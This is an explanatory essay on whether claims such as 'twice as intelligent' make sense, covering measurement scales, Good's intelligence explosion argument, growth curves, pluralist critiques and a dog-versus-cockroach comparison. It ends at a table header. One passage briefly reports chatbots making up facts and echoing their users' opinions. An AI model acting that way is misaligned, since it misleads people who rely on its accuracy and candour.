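# What "twice as intelligent" means, and why it matters for arguments about AI risk

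## The intelligence explosion argument and the kinds of measurement it uses

People often compare the intelligence of animals, humans and machines loosely. A dog seems smarter than a cockroach, but it is not obvious what anyone would measure to decide whether it is twice as smart or a thousand times as smart. The difference between ranking intelligence and measuring its amount matters in debates about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), because one of the oldest arguments there concerns how intelligence might grow. It predicts an intelligence explosion, a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI ability as AI systems help to build better AI systems. Ord (2026) warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this could speed up AI capabilities more than it speeds up safety research or society's ability to respond. Some parts of the argument only rank minds, while others treat intelligence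 as an amount, which requires a stronger kind of measurement.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the intelligence explosion argument in a few sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The argument has the following steps, including one that Good left unstated.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". (This compares the machine with every human, activity by activity.)
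2. Designing machines is one of those activities. (No comparison.)
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. (This compares the new machine with its designer.)
4. The new machine can do the same in its turn, and so can the one after it. (This compares each machine with its predecessor. Good left the step implicit; Ord writes it out as a chain in which each AI system creates the next.)
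5. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would be "left far behind". (This compares machines with humans again, and adds a claim about the size of the gap.)
6. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. (No comparison. Shorter quotations often drop the condition; Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, give it.)

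Much of the argument needs only rankings, with no numerical measure of intelligence. Suppose that the first ultraintelligent machine is the best that human designers can manage. It is a better designer than any human, so it should be able to design something better than itself. This inference has a gap, because a machine could beat every human designer by working faster or more cheaply and still produce nothing better than humans had produced, but closing the gap does not require a unit of intelligence.

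Even if each machine is more intelligent than the last, it doesn't follow that the machines will leave human intelligence "far behind". The series 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on rises at every step but never reaches 2. If the machines improved like that, every successor would beat its predecessor, but the whole line would stay close to where it began. Someone who knows only that each machine beats the last has no grounds for choosing between that series and 1, 2, 3, 4. To rule out the first series, a defender of the argument has to say something about the size of the improvements and, for an explosion, also something about how long each one takes.

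An earlier version of the argument shows how the sizes can slip in unnoticed. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one at the level of a human baby, then one at the level of the baby Newton. The only distances on this ladder are in money. Getting from lizard to baby would cost "many times the expense", and getting from baby to Newton only a small percentage more. In a note Good also explained that "explosive" meant far faster than had ever occurred before in any science. That is a claim about the pace of discovery, which historians of science could check without any scale of intelligence. (The guess for when all this would happen was 1978. Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling but thought it "odds on" that it did not.)

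### Four claims about greater intelligence

Writers on the subject move easily between four claims, and these need quite different things in order to be true or false.

The weakest claim is that A is smarter than B. It requires some way to compare them, such as a set of problems that both attempt, and A has to do better. It doesn't require a unit of intelligence, because the claim that a dog is smarter than a cockroach is true whether the difference is small or enormous.

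To say that A is twice as smart as B, we need a scale with a unit and a zero that means no intelligence at all. Later versions of Good's argument often contain claims of this type. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, whose minimum target is a machine a hundred to a thousand times above the human level. Thorstad criticizes the argument but grants, for the sake of discussion, that general intelligence is a coherent concept, and mostly attacks the assumed rates of growth. Thorstad does question the concept when the claimed ratio is very large. When someone claims that machines have become thirty-three million times as intelligent over fifty years, Thorstad thinks it fair to ask what notion of intelligence could make that true.

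The claim that intelligence doubles every so many months repeats the "twice" claim at a series of dates. It needs everything the "twice" claim needs, plus a measure that stays the same from one date to the next. If the test changes partway through, the doublings before and after the change can't be combined. People have been careless about what is doubling even with computer chips, where ratios are well defined. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) noted that Moore's law, the regular doubling in the power of chips, began as a statement about the number of transistors in a given area, but people later cited it as one about speed. The confusion had done little harm because the two had risen together. Bostrom thought they might diverge, and proposed tracking computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. The doubling time had also changed, from one year to two and back to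 about one.

A differs from B in kind if A can do something that B could never do, however long B worked at it. Such a difference does not give a ratio between A and B, and even a thousandfold advantage in speed would not establish it. In *Why do people think humans are stupid*, DragonGod raised a question of this sort about humans and future AI, which a commenter restated as whether a machine could think a thought that no human could understand, even in a billion years. A single success by B would refute a claim that A differs in kind. Proving the claim is harder, because nobody can watch B fail forever, so the proof would have to come from some knowledge of how B works.

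### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The psychologist S. S. Stevens developed the standard way of sorting such claims while addressing a dispute over whether human sensations could be measured. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated the question for seven years and ended about as divided as it began. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) argued that the members really disagreed about what "measurement" meant. He defined measurement as assigning numbers to things according to rules, and pointed out that different rules produce different kinds of scale. The kind of scale depends on how far one could change the numbers without losing the information they represent.

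An ordinal scale only ranks things by how much of a property they have. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals. A harder mineral scratches a softer one, and the Mohs scale ranks them from talc at 1 to diamond at 10. Any other numbers in the same order would work as well. Squaring every number, for example, moves diamond to 100 and leaves talc at 1, but we can still predict which minerals scratch which. So the scale cannot establish that diamond is ten times as hard as talc, because squaring changes the ratio from ten to a hundred. It also cannot establish that two differences in hardness are equal. The steps from 1 to 2 and from 9 to 10 are the same size on the original scale, but squaring makes them 3 and 19.

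Temperature in degrees Celsius is on an interval scale. Equal differences are meaningful because equal steps on the thermometer correspond to equal volumes of expansion, but the zero is a convention. We can multiply every reading by a positive constant and add another constant, as we do when we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32.

This is why 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, and 68 is only 1.36 times 50. The ratio depends on the scale, so neither ratio describes how much hotter one temperature is than the other. On the Kelvin scale, which starts from absolute zero, the temperatures are about 293 and 283, so the higher one is hotter by roughly 3.5 per cent. Ratios between differences, however, are the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. A rise from 10 to 30 degrees Celsius is twice a rise from 10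 to 20, and in Fahrenheit the two rises are 36 and 18 degrees, which is also a ratio of two to one.

Thorstad quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who considers a machine that is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This well-known comparison in the AI debate compares two differences in intelligence. It therefore makes sense on an interval scale, and no one has to say what zero intelligence would be.

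Length is measured on a ratio scale, which has a true zero and can be rescaled only by multiplying by a positive constant, as when converting inches to feet. A plank that is twice as long as another in inches is therefore also twice as long in feet. A ratio scale is the only one of the three kinds of scale on which "twice as much" has a meaning.

Stevens listed scales of intelligence among the ordinal ones, adding that they try to approximate interval scales and that psychologists have no need to define zero intelligence. If he is right, these scales can show that one person is smarter than another, but not that one is twice as smart. But he was judging the tests of 1946, and his judgment does not prove that a ratio scale of intelligence is impossible. Temperature had only interval scales until physicists found an absolute zero. Stevens also gave an example of a ratio scale from psychology.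 Experimenters had asked listeners to judge the ratios between the loudness of pairs of tones, and had used the answers to build a scale of loudness, in units called sones, on which "twice as loud" has a meaning. Anyone who defends "twice as intelligent" needs a comparable procedure for showing when two ratios of intelligence are equal. Agreement on a ranking would not be enough because, as Ord observes, researchers who agreed on how to order every AI system by intelligence would still have to decide which numbers to give them.

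### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

An intelligence explosion concerns how ability grows over time. Let A be a measure of an AI system's ability. In a common model, which Ord takes as a starting point, A rises at a rate of kA<sup>r</sup>, where k is a positive constant and the exponent r determines how strongly present ability affects further progress. If r is 0, present ability doesn't affect the rate, and A grows linearly, gaining the same amount each year. If r is 1, the rate is proportional to A, and A grows exponentially, by the same factor each year. If r is greater than 1, A grows hyperbolically, and the percentage gained each year keeps rising.

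| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Exponential | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
| Hyperbolic | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 60 |

The hyperbolic row looks the least impressive for most of its length. It follows the formula 60/(6 − t), where t is the number of years, and grows by 20 per cent in the first year, then by 25, 33, 50 and 100 per cent. It reaches 120 half a year after the last entry and 600 at 5.9 years. It passes every finite number before year 6, when it has no value. This is called a finite-time singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to do this. People who use such models typically think the curve fits for a while, perhaps over a very large range of abilities, and then stops fitting.

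Growth can also be faster than exponential without being hyperbolic, a possibility that Ord thinks the recent literature has neglected. An example is the sequence 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536, in which each number is the square of the one before. This sequence outgrows every exponential but still has a finite value at every date.

"Accelerating growth" can therefore mean several things. Thorstad separates absolute growth, the amount added, from relative growth, the percentage added. Exponential growth accelerates only in the absolute sense. It can also be slower than people expect. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 per cent a year, and twenty years with a doubling every two years. Thorstad writes that most authors have therefore had something faster in mind, and that the most common model is hyperbolic growth.

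We can't tell these curves apart on an ordinal scale, because it preserves only the order of the numbers. We can separate the linear row from the other two only if the differences between numbers can be compared. Saying that the exponential row doubles also requires a true zero.

### Definitions of intelligence and superintelligence

Most of the best-known definitions have no unit. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity, and Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Neither definition includes a number. The definition in Bostrom's 2014 book, as worded by the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, is similar but uses "greatly exceeds" instead of "much smarter".

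Good and Bostrom both compare field by field. They don't need to decide how to weigh the fields, because a system that beats everyone at everything comes out ahead under any weighting. Bostrom uses the same test to exclude companies and the scientific community. These can do many things that no individual can, but in many fields they perform much worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Neither author says how wide a margin counts as "far" or "much".

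In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) drew out what a large collection of existing definitions, many of them by psychologists, had in common: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that acts on its surroundings and receives signals back. Legg and Hutter then turn this definition into a formula that assigns a number to every agent.

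A rise in a numerical measure of intelligence does not by itself show what has increased. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) therefore distinguishes "real intelligence", which is what people would intuitively regard as intelligence, from "numerical intelligence", which is a numerical measure such as an IQ score. It also uses separate terms for a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level (an "intelligence explosion"), infinite intelligence in finite time (an "intelligence singularity"), and a rapid increase in computing resources (a "speed explosion").

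## Whether all minds can be ranked on one scale

The weakest claim about greater intelligence is that A is smarter than B, and even that assumes we can compare the two. A scratch test can show which of any two minerals is harder, but minds may not all be comparable in this way. If one animal is better at solving puzzles and another is better at remembering places, it isn't obvious that either is smarter overall.

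### The single-scale view

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), describes a "linear model" on which all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. Discussions of AI usually place "narrow" systems such as chess programs below humans in this ranking, artificial general intelligence (AGI) at about the human level, and superintelligence above it. Bostrom's 2014 book likewise places the AI of its day far below the human baseline, and describes how later systems might match one human and then all of humanity combined. The commentator Richard Hanania stated the assumption more bluntly in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, a 2023 interview with the economist Robin Hanson, saying that intelligence is a real thing on a scale that runs from bacteria to ordinary humans to Einstein and beyond.

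People who disagree about the speed of AI progress can all accept this ranking. But as Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, anyone who graphs exponential growth in intelligence puts intelligence on the vertical axis, and so assumes that it can be ordered.

The linear model also includes a judgment about how much breadth matters. A calculator beats every human at arithmetic, yet it ranks below us in the model because it can do so little else.

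*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a theory that would justify a ranking. "Intelligence realists" think that one universal process underlies all intelligence, and that we can rank brains and machines by how closely they approximate it. Even a realist need not rank everything on a single scale, because different systems might be best under different limits on time or memory. "Intelligence pluralists" think that there are many such processes, each suited to its own surroundings. A desert ant, for example, finds its way home by tracking the distances and directions it has traveled, which works very well in a featureless desert but would work badly in a forest. Realists reply that ants and humans solve the same problem, planning a route under uncertainty, by different methods. Pluralists think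 that only an outside observer would see these as the same problem.

Some pluralists conclude that comparing the intelligence of different kinds of system is meaningless. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a problem with this view. If every strategy that lets a species survive counts as intelligence, nearly everything alive is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

### The argument from arbitrary weights

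Chilson and Schwitzgebel take a more moderate position. They accept that general intelligence comes in degrees but deny that those degrees can all be ranked on a single scale. Their argument has four steps.

1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence.
2. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and a system can do well in some of them and badly in others.
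3. There is no privileged way to sort the goals and environments into types, or to decide how much each type should count.
4. An overall score requires both a sorting and a set of weights. Any such score is therefore arbitrary, because an equally plausible method would have given a very different one.

The definition in the first step is close to Legg and Hutter's, which they turned into a number by assigning a weight to each environment. So most of the disagreement is about the third step.

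The obvious way to resist that step is to weight tasks by how much they matter to humans. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that this favors whatever our species is good at. We can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads, and almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space. Faulting humans for these limits would be as fair as faulting a chess program for being unable to drive.

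Human-centered weights can be defended for some purposes. Someone who wants to know whether AI will replace human workers has a good reason to give more weight to the tasks that humans are paid for. These weights aren't arbitrary, but they suit a narrower question than which system is more intelligent. Someone worried about cyberattacks would choose different weights and might get a different ranking.

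### A worked example

Suppose that we score three systems from 0 to 10 on two abilities, planning and vision.

| System | Planning | Vision | Average with equal weights | Average with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| C | 9 | 7 | 8.0 | 7.6 |

A is ahead of B with equal weights, but B is ahead if vision has a weight of 0.7 and planning 0.3. They tie when planning has a weight of three sevenths, or about 0.43, and the scores give us no reason to prefer a weight above that to one below it.

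Even with equal weights, the ranking depends on how we divide up the abilities. Suppose we split vision into recognizing objects and judging distances, and each system gets its old vision score on both. With equal weights on the three abilities, B now leads A by 5.3 to 4.7, although neither system has changed. The ranking also depends on the units. If we take the logarithms of the scores and weight the original two abilities equally, A and B tie, because 8 × 3 and 4 × 6 are both 24.

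System C beats A and B at both planning and vision, so it has the highest combined score whatever positive weights we give the two abilities. This remains true if we rescale the scores for either ability without changing their order. The three systems form a partial order, a ranking in which some pairs can't be compared because each system in the pair is better at something.

A partial order lets us say that C is smarter than A without choosing weights or a unit. It also lets us chain comparisons. If a system D beats C at both abilities, then D also beats A. Good's argument relies on a chain like this, with each machine better than the last. The chain holds if every machine improves on its predecessor at everything on the list, but it can break if each machine is better only at most things. Suppose three machines score (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2) on three abilities. The first beats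 the second on two abilities, the second beats the third on two, and the third beats the first on two. Engineers who kept replacing a machine with one that was better at most things could end up with the machine they started with.

We can't use a partial order to say how far C is ahead of A, or to put A and B in order. A and B aren't tied either. If they were, a small improvement to A would put it ahead, but raising A's scores to 8.1 and 3.1 still leaves B better at vision, so A still doesn't rank above B.

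The more abilities we compare, the harder it is for one system to beat another at all of them. If scores on different abilities were unrelated, one of two randomly chosen systems would beat the other at everything half the time with two abilities, but only once in 512 times with ten. Adding an ability can therefore make it impossible to rank two systems that we could rank before, but it can't reverse their order, whereas changing how the abilities are weighted can.

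### Savant systems

Suppose that B is a human, A is an AI system and C is A's successor. The AI goes from being better than the human at one thing to being better at both, and it doesn't resemble the human at either stage. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) argues that AI may well develop this way. Schneider calls AI systems that have extreme abilities compared with humans but also serious deficits "savant systems", and counts the chatbots of the time among them. They could write a ten-page paper in seconds, but they made up facts and tended to echo their users' opinions. Schneider's broader term "hyperintelligence" covers both savant systems and superintelligence.

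Schneider uses "strict AGI" to mean a machine that matches a normal human across cognitive tasks. Many writers expect strict AGI to come before superintelligence, but Schneider thinks it may never exist. To build it, engineers would have to hold its best skills down to the human level, which they have no reason to do. So people waiting for a humanlike AI as a warning that superintelligence is near may never get that warning.

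This doesn't refute the single-scale view, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel recognize. If intelligence had a single scale, a machine could pass the human level with a very inhuman mix of strengths, just as hikers can pass the three-quarter mark of a mountain on different paths. They object instead that intelligence, unlike a mountain, has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think the linear model leads people to misread evidence about AI. Researchers can make changes to a picture that people don't notice but that cause an image classifier to mislabel it. Critics have taken such failures as proof that the classifier understands nothing. That would be reasonable if intelligence were a single line, because a mistake no human would make would suggest a position far below ours. But optical illusions fool humans, and we don't conclude that humans lack general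 intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same standard to enthusiasts. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but those scores tell us little about how the models will do at anything else.

### Kelly's essay and the center fielder

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) drew a stronger conclusion, that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. Kelly compares the ladder of intelligence to the old idea of a ladder of evolution with humans on the top rung. If such a ladder existed, we should be able to rank a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, but Kelly knows of no scientific evidence for any order. Squirrels can remember for years where they left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but much of their other thinking is dim compared with ours.

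*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly from Princeton's technology policy center CITP, grants that intelligence may have many dimensions but denies that this makes the comparison meaningless. Playing center field in baseball takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Major league center fielders are still far better at the position than the reply's author, because they are all better at each of those skills. They compare to the author as C compares to A.

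A commenter on the reply pointed out that we know the component skills of a center fielder, and asked whether we also know the components of intelligence. This is a fair objection. If the list of components included every possible goal and environment, hardly any system would beat another at all of them, because some odd environment would nearly always suit the weaker one. So a claim that one mind beats another at everything has to be about a limited list of abilities. Still, people can often agree on which abilities belong on a list even when they disagree about how much each should count.

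Kelly also argues that no machine will ever be in C's position, because engineers can't optimize every dimension at once. On his view, a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist would. That is plausible when the budget is fixed. But with twice the memory and computing power, a designer may be able to improve two abilities together, and a general system can call on specialist programs when it needs them. A general machine could also surpass humans in every field without matching the best specialist machines.

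Kelly also writes that AI is not getting twice as smart every three years, or even every ten, and that there is no evidence of exponential growth in intelligence by any measure. This conflicts with his report that the AI experts he asked agreed there are no metrics for intelligence. If they are right, we can't say whether intelligence is doubling at those rates or growing more slowly.

### Correlations between abilities

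These problems matter less in practice if different abilities are strongly correlated. Chilson and Schwitzgebel acknowledge that a single score loses a huge amount of information to the extent that the correlations are weak. Among humans, the correlations are fairly strong. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor, known as *g*, to explain this.

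In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander gives a correlation of 0.72 between the verbal and math scores on the SAT, the American college admission test. For comparison, the correlation between the grip strengths of a person's two hands is 0.76. If the SAT scores follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, this correlation means that for two randomly chosen students, the one with the higher math score also has the higher verbal score about three times in four. The remaining quarter of pairs are like A and B, with each student better at one of the tests. With no correlation, half of all pairs would be like this.

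The general factor is also one answer to the objection that all weights are arbitrary. A statistician can calculate the weights from the correlations between tests, so that the tests that best predict the others count most. But these weights still depend on which tests were included and who took them. With ten vocabulary tests and one test of spatial reasoning, the factor will mostly reflect vocabulary.

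The correlations also don't prove that *g* is a single thing in the brain. Alexander lists several causes that would raise or lower many scores together, including ordinary ones such as schooling, nutrition, lead exposure and age, and more basic ones such as brain size. Oldenburg and colleagues note that realists tend to see *g* as a real capacity, while pluralists tend to see it as a useful statistic. People can use *g* to predict test scores under either view.

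More seriously, *g* describes only how humans differ from one another. People with long arms tend to have long legs, but kangaroos have short arms and long legs, which could not have been predicted from data on human limbs. Similarly, a test that predicts many other abilities in humans may not predict them in a machine that works differently, so a language model's IQ score is hard to interpret. Whether other species have their own general factors is a separate empirical question.

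Alexander argues that there is a common cause for AI too. A bigger network with more training data tends to get better at many kinds of tasks, so GPT-4 beats GPT-2 at both math and verbal tests. Benchmark results fit this fairly well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that one number per model predicts most scores, although the ranking of two models can differ between domains. There is also some support for putting people and machines on a common scale. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) argues that humans and AI systems tend to make errors on the same items, provided that researchers find a good proxy for difficulty. That condition matters because a measure based on what humans find hard might miss the tasks that only machines find hard.

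This evidence makes it reasonable to rank successive models built in the same way, but it gives weaker support for ranking humans alongside them, because human abilities have different causes.

### Strength and size

Alexander doesn't think "smarter" needs a precise scale. When we say that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, we mean that he would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and so on. There may be no objective answer to whether Tyson is stronger than the bodybuilder Arnold Schwarzenegger, because one might punch harder and the other lift more. "Strength" is still a useful word because the different kinds of strength are correlated. If arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength, and neither helped in a fight, we could reasonably drop the word. Alexander thinks "intelligence" works the same way: Einstein is smarter than a toddler, but there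 may be no answer to whether he is smarter than Beethoven.

This is close to what a partial order allows, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel could accept much of it. They would disagree about how many comparisons between humans and AI are like comparing Tyson with the grandmother, and how many are like comparing him with Schwarzenegger.

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar point as a joke. The paper, dated April 1, offers seven "proofs" that no machine could ever be larger than a human. One is that "human-level largeness" has no meaning, because it could refer to height, weight, volume, or the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. The paper reasons that there are infinitely many such measures, so any future machine will surely be larger than humans on some and smaller on others. This parodies the kind of reasoning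 in Kelly's essay, though the paper appeared some weeks earlier and so can't be a reply to it.

The parody shows that having many possible measures isn't enough to make a comparison meaningless. A cargo ship is larger than a person by any measure anyone would care about. But intelligence may not resemble size in this respect, because geometry links height, weight and volume, and no comparable law links skill at chess to skill at cooking. Even for size, "twice as large" is less clear than "larger". A statue twice as tall as a person, with the same proportions, has four times the surface area and eight times the volume. All three are measured on ratio scales, yet the statue is two, four or eight times as large depending on which one is used.

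In *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, Daniel Reeves quotes the parody with approval and treats the number of dimensions as a quibble. Reeves defines AGI as the point at which we can no longer find any way in which AI is less capable than humans. That point may be hard to identify, but a growing child still becomes smarter than a chimpanzee at some point, even though the exact day is also hard to identify.

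Reeves then admits that adult humans aren't smarter than chimpanzees in every way. By Reeves's standard for AGI, humans have therefore never fully overtaken chimpanzees. Reeves replies that this stopped mattering long ago, since humans can irrigate deserts and wipe out diseases, and chimpanzees survive because we let them. This argument is better than the definition because it requires only enough of certain abilities, not superiority in all of them. A commenter on the post agreed that AI could be an existential risk but expected even very capable systems to keep doing some things that look incredibly dumb to us. The commenter thought the systems might learn to work around their weaknesses, as people switch on the light before entering a dark room, but would run into some of them in anything they attempted on a large scale.

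### Whether "intelligence" is a word like "better"

Hanson raised a different doubt in a 2011 essay, *The Betterness Explosion*. He thinks that people who predict an intelligence explosion use "intelligence" to mean mental betterness, in almost the same way that we use "better" in general. He compares their prediction to a story he expects readers to find silly, in which someone discovers a theory of betterness and uses it to become better in health, wealth, work and everything else, including improving the theory. After a few rounds, this person could own or rule the world. "Better" describes what we want, and there is little reason to think it corresponds to anything in the world that a single theory could describe. Similarly, an intelligent person or company has many useful abilities, and there is usually no quick way to improve a wide range of abilities at once. Hanson allows an exception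 for someone drugged so heavily that they can barely think, since taking away the drug will improve nearly everything they do.

Hanson's point is more about causes than rankings. We can rank one hotel above another if it is cheaper, cleaner and quieter. But "betterness" isn't a separate property that a hotel manager can increase, so the manager has to work on the prices, the cleaning and the noise. If intelligence is like that, a machine can be smarter than its designers without having any single property that it could increase to become smarter still.

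Hanson made the same case to Hanania with companies. An ordinary corporation is already a superintelligence of sorts, much more capable than any individual, and it can improve itself, but it does so slowly. (Bostrom's field-by-field test would exclude it.)

Several commenters on the 2011 essay rejected the analogy. One argued that a better cup of tea and a better planet have nothing in common that could make both better, but that different kinds of intelligent behavior may well depend on shared mechanisms, such as those for learning, and improving these would improve many abilities together. Another thought no grand theory would be necessary, because someone with a brainlike program could add neurons, check whether it got better at running mazes, and keep the changes that worked. A commenter who sided with Hanson expected each improvement to a complicated system to be harder than the one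 before.

The later history of AI favors the first objection. Alexander cites the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that clever attempts to program understanding into AI by hand have done worse than adding computing power and training data to general learning methods. Adding them improved translation, arithmetic and essay writing together, without a separate theory of each, so there was a way to raise many abilities at once. But this method required large amounts of hardware and data, which many companies could buy. Hanson mainly argued against the idea that one small project could improve itself far faster than the rest of the world, and a method open to anyone with enough money does little to support that idea.

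## Comparing a dog with a cockroach

Almost everyone would agree that a dog is smarter than a cockroach. Biologists have trained both animals and counted the neurons in their brains, so we can also use the pair to test the stronger claims about ratios, doublings and differences in kind.

### What the two animals can learn

Ivan Pavlov trained dogs to salivate at a signal that food was coming, and Watanabe and Mizunami (2007), in *Pavlov's Cockroach*, did the same with cockroaches. Five times, each insect smelled peppermint or vanilla just before a drop of sugar water touched its mouth, and smelled the other odor without sugar. Half an hour later, the cockroaches salivated more at the odor that had come with sugar, but not at the other one. Insects tested a day later showed the same effect. It did not appear when the sugar came before the odor, so the cockroaches had learned that the odor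 predicted sugar. Until then, scientists had shown conditioned salivation only in dogs and humans.

Cockroaches can also learn from very little experience. Arican, Bulk and colleagues (2020), in *Cockroaches Show Individuality in Learning and Memory During Classical and Operant Conditioning*, trained them to extend their mouthparts in response to an odor paired with sugar. Most of the insects that learned did so after a single pairing, although a substantial share never learned. In a T-shaped maze, the experimenters shone a bright light on each cockroach for five minutes whenever it entered the arm it had chosen on its first run. From the third run onward, the cockroaches chose the other arm more often than chance. A second group had only three runs and still preferred the arm without the light the next day.

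Dogs can do all this, and a few can also learn the names of objects. According to *Word Generalization by a Dog (Canis familiaris)*, a border collie called Rico could fetch about 200 objects by name, and another called Chaser knew more than 1,000. In *Acquisition and long-term memory of object names*, Dror, Miklósi and colleagues (2021) gave six gifted dogs a week to learn the names of 12 new toys. The dogs typically learned the names and remembered them when tested up to two months later.

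Most dogs can't do this. *Investigating responses to object-labels in the domestic dog (Canis familiaris)* reports a test of 20 dogs whose owners said they knew a few words, about five on average. The dogs did better than chance as a group, but only one did so reliably as an individual. Breed alone doesn't explain the talent. All seven successful dogs in *Word learning dogs (Canis familiaris) provide an animal model* were border collies, but most of the border collies in the study learned no names.

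On this list of tasks, a gifted dog is at least as good as a cockroach at everything and better at something, so it comes out ahead whatever weights we choose. An ordinary dog might only tie. The list is also short, and people chose the tasks. Insects may be better than much larger animals at some things. The biologist Antoine Wystrach, quoted in the sources for a Kurzgesagt video about AI, thinks that ants probably use more kinds of cue to find their way than humans do. If we added tasks that are easier with antennae or are done in the dark, the cockroach might win a few of them. The dog would then be better at most things, or at most of the things people care about, but not at everything.

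### Three ways to calculate a ratio

The most obvious candidate for a ratio is the number of neurons, which has a true zero. *Arthropod spatial cognition* (Pfeffer and Wolf, 2020) gives 1.2 million for the cockroach. To count the dog's neurons, Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues dissolved brain tissue in detergent and counted the cell nuclei (*Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, 2017). Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues used the same method on an African elephant (*The elephant brain in numbers*, 2014).

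| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Cockroach | 1.2 million | (no cortex) |
| Dog | 2.25 billion | 0.53 billion |
| Brown bear | 9.6 billion | 0.25 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | 16.3 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

By this measure, a dog is about 1,900 times as intelligent as a cockroach, but an elephant is also three times as intelligent as a human. The cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement, holds 97.5 per cent of the elephant's neurons. *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants* suggests that the cerebellum's size may be related to the trunk, which contains about 90,000 bundles of muscle.

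We could count only the neurons in the cortex, which puts humans ahead of elephants by about three to one. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues favor this count, but they had earlier proposed that cognitive ability increases with the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum together. The elephant has 256 billion neurons in those two regions, far more than we do, so they concluded that the cortex is what matters. Revising the hypothesis was reasonable, but they chose among the measures by assuming that humans are smarter than elephants. The cortical count therefore isn't independent evidence of how much smarter we are.

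The ranking of other animals also depends on which neurons are counted. The bear has four times as many neurons as the dog overall but fewer than half as many in the cortex, about the same number as a cat. Jardim-Messeder and colleagues examined two dogs and only one bear. A cockroach has no cortex. Its mushroom bodies, which help it remember smells and places, might be the nearest equivalent, and *Dopamine- and Tyrosine Hydroxylase-Immunoreactive Neurons in the Brain of the American Cockroach* reports about 200,000 of their main type of cell on each side of the brain. The dog's cortex has about 1,300 times as many neurons as both sides combined.

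Pfeffer and Wolf think an animal's neuron count is a poor guide to its cognitive power. Large animals need more neurons just to run their larger muscles and sense organs, and cognitive power also depends on how neurons connect. According to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, the number of cortical neurons varies by 100 per cent or more from person to person, and nobody would conclude from this alone that some people are twice as intelligent as others.

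Counting the tasks an animal can master can give much smaller ratios. Suppose the list has four tasks: salivating at a learned signal, remembering the signal the next day, avoiding the unpleasant arm of a maze, and fetching an object by name. Chaser can presumably do all four and a cockroach the first three, so Chaser is 1.33 times as intelligent. But we have no rule for deciding where one task ends and the next begins. If we count each of Chaser's 1,000 names as a separate task, the score is 1,003 to 3, and the ratio is 334. If we replace Chaser with an ordinary dog that knows no names, the ratio is 1 either way.

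Speed of learning might even favor the cockroach. No animal can learn that an odor predicts sugar from fewer than one pairing, so a dog can at best tie with a cockroach that learns from one. Comparing hours of training would make the dog look very slow. In *Awake fMRI Reveals Brain Regions for Novel Word Detection in Dogs*, owners spent about ten minutes a day for two to six months teaching 12 dogs to fetch two objects by name. That adds up to between 10 and 30 hours, whereas a cockroach can have five pairings of odor and sugar in less than an hour. But learning a name is harder than learning a smell. A fair comparison would use the same lesson for both animals, and the ratio would depend on which lesson we chose.

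| Measure | Dog's score divided by cockroach's | Doublings between them |
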